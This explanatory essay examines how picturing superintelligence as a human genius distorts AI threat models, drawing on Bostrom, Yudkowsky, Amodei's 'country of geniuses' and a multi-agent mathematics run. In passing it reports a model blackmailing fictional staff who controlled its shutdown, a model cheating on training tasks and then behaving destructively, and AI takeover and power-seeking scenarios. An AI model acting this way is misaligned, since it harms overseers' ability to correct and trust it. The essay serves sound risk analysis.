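# Picturing superintelligence as a human genius, and how the picture distorts threat models

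## The picture of superintelligence as a very clever person

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all areas people care about. Writers have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s, mostly without such a system to study, so they and their readers have had to imagine one. They usually imagine a human genius, like Einstein but even smarter. This human-genius picture gives the system human strengths and weaknesses, a human pace and a human way of dealing with others. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that may lack them.

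Picturing superintelligence as a very clever person shapes threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm, by what route, and what would have to be true for the harm to occur. A bank that expects burglars buys a vault door, but the door won't stop a clerk who steals using a password. Expectations about AI based on human geniuses can be wrong in the same way, making the danger look larger or smaller than it is, or leading people to look for it in the wrong place.

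Two terms from present-day AI will come up often. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little direction along the way. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run many instances at once from the same weights, the numbers set during training.

### Definitions that measure machines against people

The comparison with clever people goes back to the first definitions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He needed the comparison to argue that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, since designing machines is one of those activities and the machine could therefore design a better one. The definition sets a minimum level of ability and leaves the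 machine's character open. Good's remarks on engineering suggest a machine unlike a person. He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, and thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations running side by side.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also defined superintelligence by comparison with humans. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from dealing with other people and judging wisely to having original ideas in science. The intellect could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects,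 and they do far worse than one human brain at some tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". That test is slightly odd, since conversation is a typically human activity. By 2014 Bostrom was more willing to count groups. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his book *Superintelligence*, lists three forms: a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice.

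In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) draws two lines to challenge the habit of measuring intelligence by human standards. The first runs from the "village idiot" on the left to Einstein on the right, which is how intelligence looks in daily life, because people deal socially only with other people. The second places the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and continues to the right. Distance on this line represents difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart.

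The choice of scale changes forecasts substantially. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, supposes that computers gain two points a year on an imaginary IQ scale. If the average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, machines take fifty years to go from average to Einstein's level, and some people can still outthink them throughout. But evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, about five million to get from there to humans, and no further time to produce Einstein, who was a product of ordinary variation. On a scale that reflects those distances, the average person might score 98 and Einstein 100, so machines would cross the gap in one year. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), other measures, such as the number of neurons, give a similar picture.

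Not everyone accepts the drawing. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged way off on the right. Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap, but Hofstadter had a point, because the answer depends on the unit. Measured by contributions to physics, the village idiot stands next to the chimpanzee and Einstein stands nearly alone. Nor does a small difference between brains have to mean a short stretch of engineering. The best Go program of 1997 could beat an eleven-year-old only with a large handicap in its favor, and it took some eighteen years more before a program beat the champion Lee Sedol. (The *Superintelligence FAQ* draws the opposite lesson from the same history, since the last leg, from never having beaten a professional to beating Lee, took about six months.)

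The drawing places minds on a single line, so a reader can accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about distance and still imagine the mind at the far right as a human genius, like Einstein but with more of every ability.

### Why a person comes to mind

People are the only general intelligences that anyone has had long experience of. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add an evolutionary explanation in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a web companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that human brains evolved to predict other humans, which people do by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works well when the two minds are alike. When they are not, it produces images like the covers of old pulp magazines, on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. The illustrators presumably had no theory of why a giant insect would want a human woman,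 but imagined themselves in the alien's place and found the attraction natural.

The word "genius" adds a stock character who is brilliant and awkward, often with a career of early promise, years of study and one great discovery. Baudson (2016), in *The Mad Genius Stereotype*, surveyed 1,029 German adults and found two views of gifted people, of which the one pairing high ability with social and emotional trouble was twice as common as the more flattering one. This stereotype describes gifted people poorly. *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals* (2023) cites studies in which they did not differ from others in mental disorders, motivation, life satisfaction or satisfaction with their relationships.

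Bostrom complained in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) that people stereotype superintelligent machines as particularly clever math nerds. Yudkowsky met a related difficulty in his fiction. He wanted to show how much a superintelligence could work out from very little data, but readers asked to picture a single machine looking through a webcam would not grant it even the ingenuity that they would use themselves. He wrote instead about a civilization with thousands of Einsteins thinking for decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later used a similar device, a "country" of 50 million geniuses. Such devices overcome readers' disbelief by having them picture more people.

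### Four assumptions, and a water company

A hypothetical case shows what else people assume when they picture a superintelligence as a very clever person. A water company lets an AI agent schedule its pumps, and its security officer has to write a threat model for the agent. With no better guide, she imagines a brilliant engineer who has turned against the company.

The officer has now assumed that the agent's skills go together as a person's do, so that if it can find an obscure flaw in control software, it can surely read a pressure gauge. Bostrom warned against this kind of inference in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that an artificial intellect might easily avoid some human errors and yet make others that "not even the most hapless human would make". Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call such mixtures of ability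 "strange intelligence". The company's agent might find the flaw and then misread the gauge. If the officer has watched it misread gauges, she will underestimate the chance of a break-in, and if she has watched it find flaws, she will overestimate its chance of carrying out the rest of the plan.

The imagined engineer also works at a human pace. A human intruder would need weeks to learn the system, so the officer reads the access logs every Friday. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, digital components are ten million times faster than neurons, and signals between them are about two million times faster. Those figures describe parts, and the speed advantage of a whole system at a real task will be much lower. Still, an agent that learned the system in one afternoon would make the Friday reading pointless. Other steps would take as long as before. If the main valve takes six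 hours to close no matter who gives the order, a guard at the valve may be a better purchase than faster log software.

The officer also has to consider how many engineers there are. With a human suspect, the officer can cancel one badge, look into one past and close the case. Software can be copied, and Bostrom put the cost of an extra copy, excluding hardware, at close to zero. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, pointed out that copies can start with everything their predecessors knew. If four hundred towns run their pumps with instances of the same model, shutting down the one that misbehaves leaves 399 with the same dispositions. The officer should, however, distinguish the advantage of numbers from that of speed. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, somebody who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side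 by side would be only a little faster than one. Copying also helps the defense, because the officer can put a copy of the agent through a thousand simulated emergencies before it controls a pump, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

The picture also gives the agent a social style and a set of motives. The officer expects the agent to be clumsy with people, like the stock genius, so she does not worry that it might talk the night shift into opening a gate. But Bostrom's definition includes social skills, and the *Superintelligence FAQ* treats persuasion as a skill that a sufficiently able system could learn like any other. She also expects the agent to have a grievance, like the renegade, and looks for signs of one. But Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve, or in one that cares only about making paperclips and resists every attempt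 to change that. An agent with no grudge could let a reservoir run dry if its target counted only the cost of pumping. If the officer watched for resentment, she would miss this danger, and she might also prepare for a rebellion that nothing in the system gives her reason to expect.

### Neither a person nor a lawn mower

Thinking of AI as a machine instead can lead to mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must have the traits of familiar machines, such as rigidity or literal-mindedness. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both this and anthropomorphism, even in arguments that would support their own view that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. They dismiss the claim that AIs will turn on humanity out of anger at unpaid work, because it assumes humanlike emotions. They also dismiss the story in which an AI blindly carries out its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people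 wanted something else, because it treats the AI like a runaway lawn mower. A system good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, but they worry that it would not care.

Their main example of mechanomorphism is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989 an interviewer asked Kasparov whether a computer would one day be world champion. He called the idea ridiculous and said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. (In 1965 Good had similarly given machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.) In February 1996 Kasparov played an early version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In the first game it gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage of a kind he believed computers could not recognize. Kasparov lost that game but won the match, mostly by giving the computer no concrete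 goal to calculate toward. He concluded that he could stay ahead of computers for a few more years, but he lost to Deep Blue the following year.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Kasparov pictured the machine as a human player without intuition, and so expected it to miss the moves that humans find by intuition. Deep Blue did lack intuition. It judged each position by a simple method and spent nearly all its computing power on looking further ahead. By searching enormous numbers of positions, it found the same moves. They call Kasparov's error "only anthropomorphism with an extra step" because he still took the human way of playing as the only way to play well. One chess match is weak evidence for a claim about minds in general. They also put less emphasis on Kasparov's earlier success: his idea of how the machine differed from a person was good enough to win him the 1996 match, though he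 wrongly assumed that the weakness would last.

People who agree that the human-genius picture distorts still disagree about whether it understates or overstates the danger. Yudkowsky and Bostrom think it mostly understates the danger, because it leads people to imagine only abilities near the bottom of the possible range and leaves out speed and copying. The writer Venkatesh Rao thinks it overstates the danger. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-3, Rao accepts the ordinary engineering risks of AI but traces the special fear of it to people who take traits they see in themselves, such as intelligence and intention, and stretch them into "super" versions. Rao objects that they do this by extrapolating some convenient number, such as how many moves ahead a program looks, and that by this measure a printed bus schedule "thinks" a thousand moves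 ahead. This is a fair warning against inferring general ability from a single measure. Rao also argues that there must be something it is like to be the system before anyone has special reason to fear it. That is harder to accept, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov with no passion for chess and, as far as anyone knows, no experience of any kind.

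## Amodei's thought experiment of a country of 50 million geniuses

The most influential current version of the human-genius picture describes a whole population of geniuses. Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, makes the AI model Claude, coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the good that AI might do. The phrase sums up his definition of what he calls powerful AI.

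By that definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing. It has every interface available to a person working remotely and can use them to order materials or direct experiments, with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. Given a task that takes days or weeks, it works independently and asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment by computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can act separately or work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". Apart from the comparisons with Nobel Prize winners and the most capable humans, the definition describes a very large and fast remote workforce rather than a genius.

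In February 2025, after an AI summit in Paris, Anthropic told governments that AI would soon be best thought of as "an entirely new state" of highly intelligent people. Amodei set out the full thought experiment in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He supposes that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in about 2027. It has 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and it takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. He casts the reader as the national security adviser of a major state and asks what the adviser should worry about.

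Amodei has five worries about the country. The country itself might be hostile, which he calls "autonomy risks". Terrorists might use some of its people, or a dictator might own all of them. Even a peaceful country might wreck other economies by trading with them, and its inventions might destabilize the world indirectly. He thinks a competent adviser would probably describe the country as the most serious national security threat in a century, possibly ever.

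The 50 million is an illustrative figure, since the definition specifies only "millions". It became a firm prediction in the headline of *Country of geniuses in a data center*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), according to which every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Adding up minds this way is also doubtful, because fifty million copies of the same model may know no more than a single copy, whereas fifty million different laureates would know far more than one.

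### Which of the five risks need geniuses

One way to test how much the thought experiment depends on genius is to suppose that each resident is only about as good at its job as an ordinary trained professional, while the residents' numbers, speed and obedience stay the same.

The autonomy risk then shrinks, though it does not vanish. Amodei gives his country "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and points out that people once feared the same of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Those countries had ordinary populations, but they also had armies, mines and factories. Fifty million is a little more than the population of Spain, which nobody expects to conquer the world even though its people have bodies. If the AIs took ten actions for every one a human takes, they could do the desk work of 500 million people. This would make them formidable at cyberattacks, but to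 conquer the world they would also need weapons, or people willing to act for them. Amodei replies that they could take over existing robots, design new ones, and manipulate or pay large numbers of humans. Paying people takes money more than brilliance. Still, going from serious damage to ruling the world seems to require either genius or a much larger lead in speed.

Genius has little to do with whether the country would choose to attack. Amodei's evidence comes from models of 2025 and earlier, which were not superintelligent. In one laboratory experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. Amodei also argues that AI systems may not keep one another in check as people do. People vary enormously, while AI companies use similar training methods and may build on a very small number of base models, so many systems could fail in the same way at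 once. Competent systems that share a flaw could therefore do more harm than brilliant ones that disagree with one another.

The size of the country is almost irrelevant to misuse for destruction, because the danger is that one person could get help from one of its residents. Amodei reasons that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, which few people have together. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. An AI that could coach an average person for weeks or months would give the ability to people who have the motive. Amodei calls this "a genius in everyone's pocket", but a competent virologist could provide the help he describes, given the patience to guide a novice through each step as technical support does. He says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were already helping in several relevant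 areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success. Genius matters for more exotic threats, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing life might be unable to digest.

The objection Amodei rates highest here concerns attackers' patience and motives, not intelligence. Most disturbed loners may lack the patience for a project that takes several months, however well they are coached, and a disease doesn't suit the military fantasies many of them have. He considers this weak protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists do have patience and a single successful attack would be enough.

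The risk that someone uses the residents to seize power depends mainly on who commands them. Amodei's list of worrying owners begins with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and clerks, and some of them will refuse the worst orders. Obedient AI systems would remove that limit. Much of what Amodei fears at home, such as reading every message in a country and listing the disloyal, is clerical work on a vast scale, which merely competent residents could do. His argument about threats abroad depends much more on the residents being geniuses. He imagines a "virtual Bismarck" planning strategy, AI that finds and strikes nuclear submarines, and rival countries as helpless as mice in a war with humans. If the residents were only competent, their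 owner would be a much worse tyrant than a dictator today but might still not dare to attack a nuclear power.

The economic risk hardly depends on AI being a genius. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and those jobs do not require genius. He expects trouble because AI improves quickly and covers finance, consulting and law at the same time, so a worker who loses one kind of job cannot easily move to another. His estimate of the revenue at stake also does not require AI to be better than the workers it replaces. Labor earns about $60 trillion a year worldwide, so a company that supplied labor at 20% of the human price and won 25% of the market would take in $3 trillion (60 × 0.20 × 0.25).

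Only some of the indirect effects Amodei describes seem to require genius. Some follow from very fast progress in biology, such as much longer lives or altered human intelligence, and he argues that this progress depends on talent. In the earlier essay, he observes that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for gene editing. If he is right, fifty million competent laboratory workers would bring about far fewer of these changes than fifty million geniuses would. But he also worries about people becoming addicted to AI companions, or letting an AI tell them what to do at every moment, and an AI only has to be good company and always available to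 cause that.

Some critics doubt that the residents would be geniuses. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. Wolf had been a straight-A student but turned out to be a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks that companies are training models to be students of that kind, good at answering questions and poor at asking new ones. His remark that language models had generated no new knowledge is out of date after the mathematics of 2026, but he had expected elegant proofs soon and set the bar for an Einstein at opening new fields. If he is right, new science would cause fewer upheavals, but a dictator would still want the models because they would be compliant.

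### Ten times faster, or hundreds

Amodei writes in one sentence that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that the country therefore takes ten cognitive actions for every one that everyone else takes. His definition gives a third figure for speed, 10 to 100 times, which he based in 2024 on how long a model took to read a page (a couple of seconds) and to write one (perhaps 20 seconds). The most likely way to reconcile these figures is that a fast system spends much of its time waiting. Amodei warns in the definition that the physical world or other software may hold the system back.

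The assumed thinking speed matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose a weapons project would take people 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 waiting for cells to grow. At ten times human speed, the thinking takes 9 days and the whole project 19. At 300 times, the thinking takes about seven hours and the project a little over 10 days, so a thirtyfold increase in speed cuts the total by less than half. But if the project is a break-in to a computer network, with 90 days of thinking and no waiting, the same increase cuts the total from 9 days to about seven hours. A government that meets weekly could respond to the slower attack, but for the faster one it would need defenses that act without a meeting.

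Amodei argued in 2024 that even a country of geniuses could not transform the world in days. Intelligence, he wrote, "isn't magic fairy dust". Experiments take time, some data does not exist yet, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project that lacks data may gain little from more intelligence. He added that human constraints, such as laws and the rules for clinical trials, also slow progress. An AI willing to break laws or harm people could skip the trials, so an adviser planning for a hostile country should expect it to move faster than the helpful one in Amodei's optimistic essay.

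### Many personas or one goal

The analogy is weakest on motives, as Amodei admits. Human motives fall within a familiar range, while the geniuses in his imagined country could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations".

Amodei argues against one well-known account of what these geniuses would want. In that account, a model trains on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and keeps doing so in the real world, at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks this account mistakes a loose argument about incentives for proof. In his view, it assumes that a model is "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much messier. A model first picks up a vast range of humanlike motivations,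 or "personas", from human writing. He believes later training selects among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal.

One of his examples comes from Anthropic's real training environments. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its tasks, but left openings for cheating. Claude cheated, and then began behaving destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. The company solved the problem by instead asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, and explaining that this would help the company understand the environments. The effect of the new wording is easier to explain if the model was working out which character it was supposed to be than if it was pursuing one fixed goal by any means available.

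The models could still be dangerous, and Amodei does not claim otherwise. A persona could be paranoid or violent, or enjoy power for its own sake. A model might conclude that it was in a video game and that winning meant eliminating every other player. His argument implies that a safety team should look for unpredictable flaws in a model's character as well as calculated plans to gather resources. It also gives the human-genius picture some support, since a system that learned from human writing may have humanlike traits.

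The people Amodei criticized say he got their views wrong. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would produce the same results as one that wanted only paperclips, and that writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict. He agrees that current models are psychologically complex, but he thinks the complexity is a way of coping with their limitations and expects it to disappear as they improve.

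Yudkowsky's reply addresses the word "goal" better than the word "focused". If a hundred goals lead to the same conduct as one, the conduct is still single-minded, and Amodei says he doesn't find single-minded conduct in existing models. The main disagreement is about whether more capable models will also lack this single-mindedness. Amodei's evidence comes from systems Anthropic has already built, so it can't show what much stronger ones will be like. Mowshowitz's forecast rests on an argument about which kinds of mind are effective, and it can't be checked until such systems exist.

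### What the word "country" adds

The analogy is useful to officials. A national security adviser may have no idea how to assess a neural network, but knows to ask what a new state wants, what it can do, who controls it and how it will affect trade. An adviser who pictured one renegade genius would ask about cunning and grievance, and would probably never consider the labor market. Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, finds the metaphor useful for conveying scale, because people tune out large numbers until they think of something like the population of Spain at work.

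The word "country" also implies things that do not exist here. Brake, in *The Metaphor is the Message* (2026), objects to its implications of governance, sovereignty and citizenship, and asks why Amodei did not write of a "collection" of geniuses. Governments deter other countries by threatening something their rulers value, and negotiate with those countries' foreign ministries, but fifty million copies of a model have neither rulers nor a ministry. They also have no border, since many would be working inside the adviser's own country, for its banks and hospitals and perhaps for the adviser.

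Citizens also usually have some interests in common. Copies of a model share an origin, but two copies that work for rival companies follow opposing instructions. On the other hand, copies of one model might coordinate almost perfectly, so assuming that they collaborate as humans do may underestimate them. Mowshowitz notes that people keep one another's power in balance partly because each person can be in only one place, grows old, and has to rely on others who may not cooperate. The word "country" can therefore lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how well the copies would work together, and an adviser can learn which error is larger only from evidence about how groups of agents behave.

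In Amodei's list, the country is first a hostile power, then a supply of mercenaries, then a dictator's property, then a trading partner. Each calls for a different defense, so a single plan for "the country" would leave gaps. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, which would help against a terrorist but do nothing about a dictator with a datacenter. (Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 such companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.) Refusing to sell chips to the dictator would not stop a terrorist who rents a model at home.

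Hagens, who usually writes about energy and the environment, says the thought experiment leaves out physical resources. A country has a metabolism, he writes, and a datacenter consumes power, water, copper and concrete that other users also want. For a threat model this is partly good news, because anything that needs a power station has a weak point. Amodei says little about energy, but he calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest single bottleneck, and his main proposal against autocracies is to deny them access to both.

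*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes that proposal from an international relations perspective. It argues that a government assessing a foreign threat should ask whether the other state is aggressive, while Amodei asks whether it is autocratic. The essay also faults him for leaving out the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to defend itself look like threats to another. Amodei would counter a hostile country of geniuses with a friendly one of comparable strength, but the other side would have the same reason to build its own.

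Others question whether Amodei believes the adviser's report in his own thought experiment. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim compares the scale of the threat with Amodei's proposed remedy, which begins with laws requiring AI companies to disclose how they test and manage their models. California passed such a law in September 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. Hashim argues that if powerful AI may be one or two years away, there is no time to start with disclosure and add binding rules later. Amodei had already argued in the essay that rules written too early can waste effort on "safety theater" and cause a backlash, and that stronger measures need stronger evidence. This is a reasonable view of regulation in general, but it fits badly with an emergency that he dates to about 2027.

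Mowshowitz also objects that the thought experiment treats the country's abilities as fixed. The population of a real country doesn't become much more intelligent every few months, but a country of AI researchers would start building better AI at once. He therefore thinks that asking what it would do over several years with its current abilities is "mostly asking a wrong question". Amodei himself writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, and that models may build their successors without human help within one or two years. In 2024 he expected the effect to be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would become the limit. But the adviser in his thought experiment is given a population of 50 million with fixed abilities, and could easily prepare for the country as it was in 2027 and be surprised by how much more capable it had become by 2028.

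## Ten thousand agents on one mathematics problem: advantages that no person has

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 88 hours. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

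According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the run began on September 1, when its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. They set agents to work on all the open ones, using a new model that was still in training. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction. The researchers took this as a sign of where to concentrate, so they moved agents from the other problems and gave them the new result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. When the agents had their proof, another model spent 17 hours translating it into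 Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

Credit for the result is disputed. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several closely related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to that work. OpenAI says none of them saw the work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

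### 440 years of work in four days

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, a person would need 440 years to work that long. The true figure for the winning group is probably lower, because some agents joined partway through. Agent-hours are also a poor measure of how much human work the run replaced.

An agent writes far more text in an hour than a person does. OpenAI reports that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write, in solving Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents produced all of it, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or roughly 30 words, about twelve times as fast as people talk. But much of that text must have gone into dead ends, and copies of one model are likely to try the same dead ends. A mathematician also learns over a career, so the thirtieth year is usually worth more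 than the first. The agents' 440 years were split among ten thousand of them, so none had more than 88 hours to learn from.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems together would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour.

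That cost is likely to fall quickly. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. If this continued, a $5 million run would cost about $1,200 after six years and about $5 after ten. A threat model in which only a rich company or government can put ten thousand agents on one task may therefore hold for only a few years.

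### Speed and numbers

Several writers listed the advantages of digital minds before anyone could observe most of them. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts them into better hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human handicaps such as bias. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten. Five concern hardware: faster components, faster internal communication, more components, more storage, and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. The other five concern software: it is easy to edit and duplicate, its copies can share goals and memories, and designers can add new modules. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages, all of which increase with computing power. The three lists overlap heavily.

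Serial speed, the rate at which one mind gets through a chain of thoughts, is the easiest advantage to picture. Sotala points out that even a small lead adds up: a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month every year. Present systems have a much larger lead on some tasks. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports that the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, without serious mathematical help from him. If a doctoral student would have needed a month of 160 working hours, the model was about 160 times as fast. Bostrom's comparison of computer parts with neurons suggested ratios in the millions, but nobody has seen a whole system come close to that ratio on a research problem. The "speed explosion" that Sotala describes is also conjecture. In that scenario, digital researchers design faster computers, move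 onto them, and design the next generation sooner, until they are limited by something like the time needed to build the machines.

Sotala roughly estimated that a digital mind could spread to 12,000 copies by breaking into other people's computers, assuming that it was no better at this than the best malware authors and that home computers became a hundred times more powerful. OpenAI has since paid to run nearly that many on a single problem. Hardware limits the number of copies, so a threat model should cover who controls enough chips to run them, and whether anyone would notice if those chips were running something other than their intended work.

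The run does not reveal how much the numbers helped. OpenAI increased the number of agents, gave them a new result to build on and improved the model all within four days, so any of these changes could have made the difference. (Experiments that compare groups of agents with single ones give better evidence, and the next section covers them.)

### Copying skill, memory and experience

A copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas a human child, as Sotala notes, needs two or three decades before it can do productive work and costs more than $200,000 to raise to eighteen in the United States. When a further trained version of the model became available during OpenAI's run, the researchers used this advantage by moving the agents onto it. This made the whole workforce more skilled in the middle of the job, which no employer has been able to do with people.

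Copies share faults as well as skills, which is presumably one reason the researchers encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Bostrom counted shared goals as an advantage because human organizations waste much effort disagreeing about purpose, but copies given different instructions may not keep the same goals.

Mathematicians noticed the models' advantage in memory at once. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) thinks a key reason for the models' success is that they have taken in all of past mathematics, which no human can do. A specialist in fluids may never meet the number theory technique that would solve their problem, while a model has at least been trained on both fields. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI's working memory, the material it can consider at one time, can be far larger than a person's.

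Models can also take in and produce information very quickly. According to Genewein and colleagues, current language models can read several books in seconds. This speed helps wherever the work consists of text or code, but it helps in the physical world only to the extent that the system has sensors and machinery that can keep up.

Direct sharing of experience is only partly established, and a population of agents that instantly knows everything any member has learned is still a forecast. Genewein and colleagues describe identical copies that pool what they learn by averaging the changes that each copy's experience makes to the network. Companies already do this during training, when they spread the work over many chips. OpenAI's agents, however, seem to have shared their findings through messages and written digests. They sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, or one for every 48,000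 tokens they wrote, so most of their writing went into their own work. Genewein and colleagues also warn that an observer cannot always learn how to make decisions from a record of someone else's decisions.

### Pausing and editing

Unlike a person, software can stop in the middle of a thought and resume it a year later on a different computer. Sotala imagined copying a digital mind while it was rested and eager, then replacing each tired copy with the saved one, though he noted that an AI might never need the capacity for boredom. Saving, restoring and moving programs is routine, so this advantage is well established. Switching off a misbehaving agent may therefore achieve little if a saved copy exists elsewhere. Investigators can also restore the agent to the moment before it misbehaved and run it again under different conditions, which they can't do with a human suspect.

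Developers routinely edit models by training them further. Sotala imagined a more ambitious kind of editing, in which a system that understands its own design makes thousands of altered copies, tests them all and keeps the best. It might even add a new sense, such as one that perceives the structure of software as directly as the visual system perceives color. He also warned that a mind able to edit its own motives might simply make itself believe that it had reached its goals. AI systems already help to develop their successors, but a system that rebuilds itself with full understanding of how it works is still conjecture.

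The established kind of editing is enough to undermine a threat model. A background check on an employee stays roughly valid for years, but in the Navier–Stokes run, the model that finished the job differed slightly from the one that had started it four days earlier. Anyone who had safety-tested the first version could only have inferred that the results held for the second.

The run also fits Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence unevenly. It was fast and used an enormous collective, but whether it had quality, meaning the ability to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, depends on how the agents found the proof. Genewein and colleagues avoid this question by comparing a system with groups of experts. To count as superintelligent, it must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, take at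 most a tenth of the time, and do this on virtually every kind of task. Even a machine smarter than Einstein in every field could fall short of that definition. The Navier–Stokes run arguably meets the standard for speed, but only on one problem in one field.

### Some disadvantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues also list disadvantages. Analog computing, which uses continuous physical quantities, could in principle use less energy than digital computing. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while ten thousand agents need a datacenter. A digital system also has to convert signals between analog and digital form whenever it senses or moves something in the physical world.

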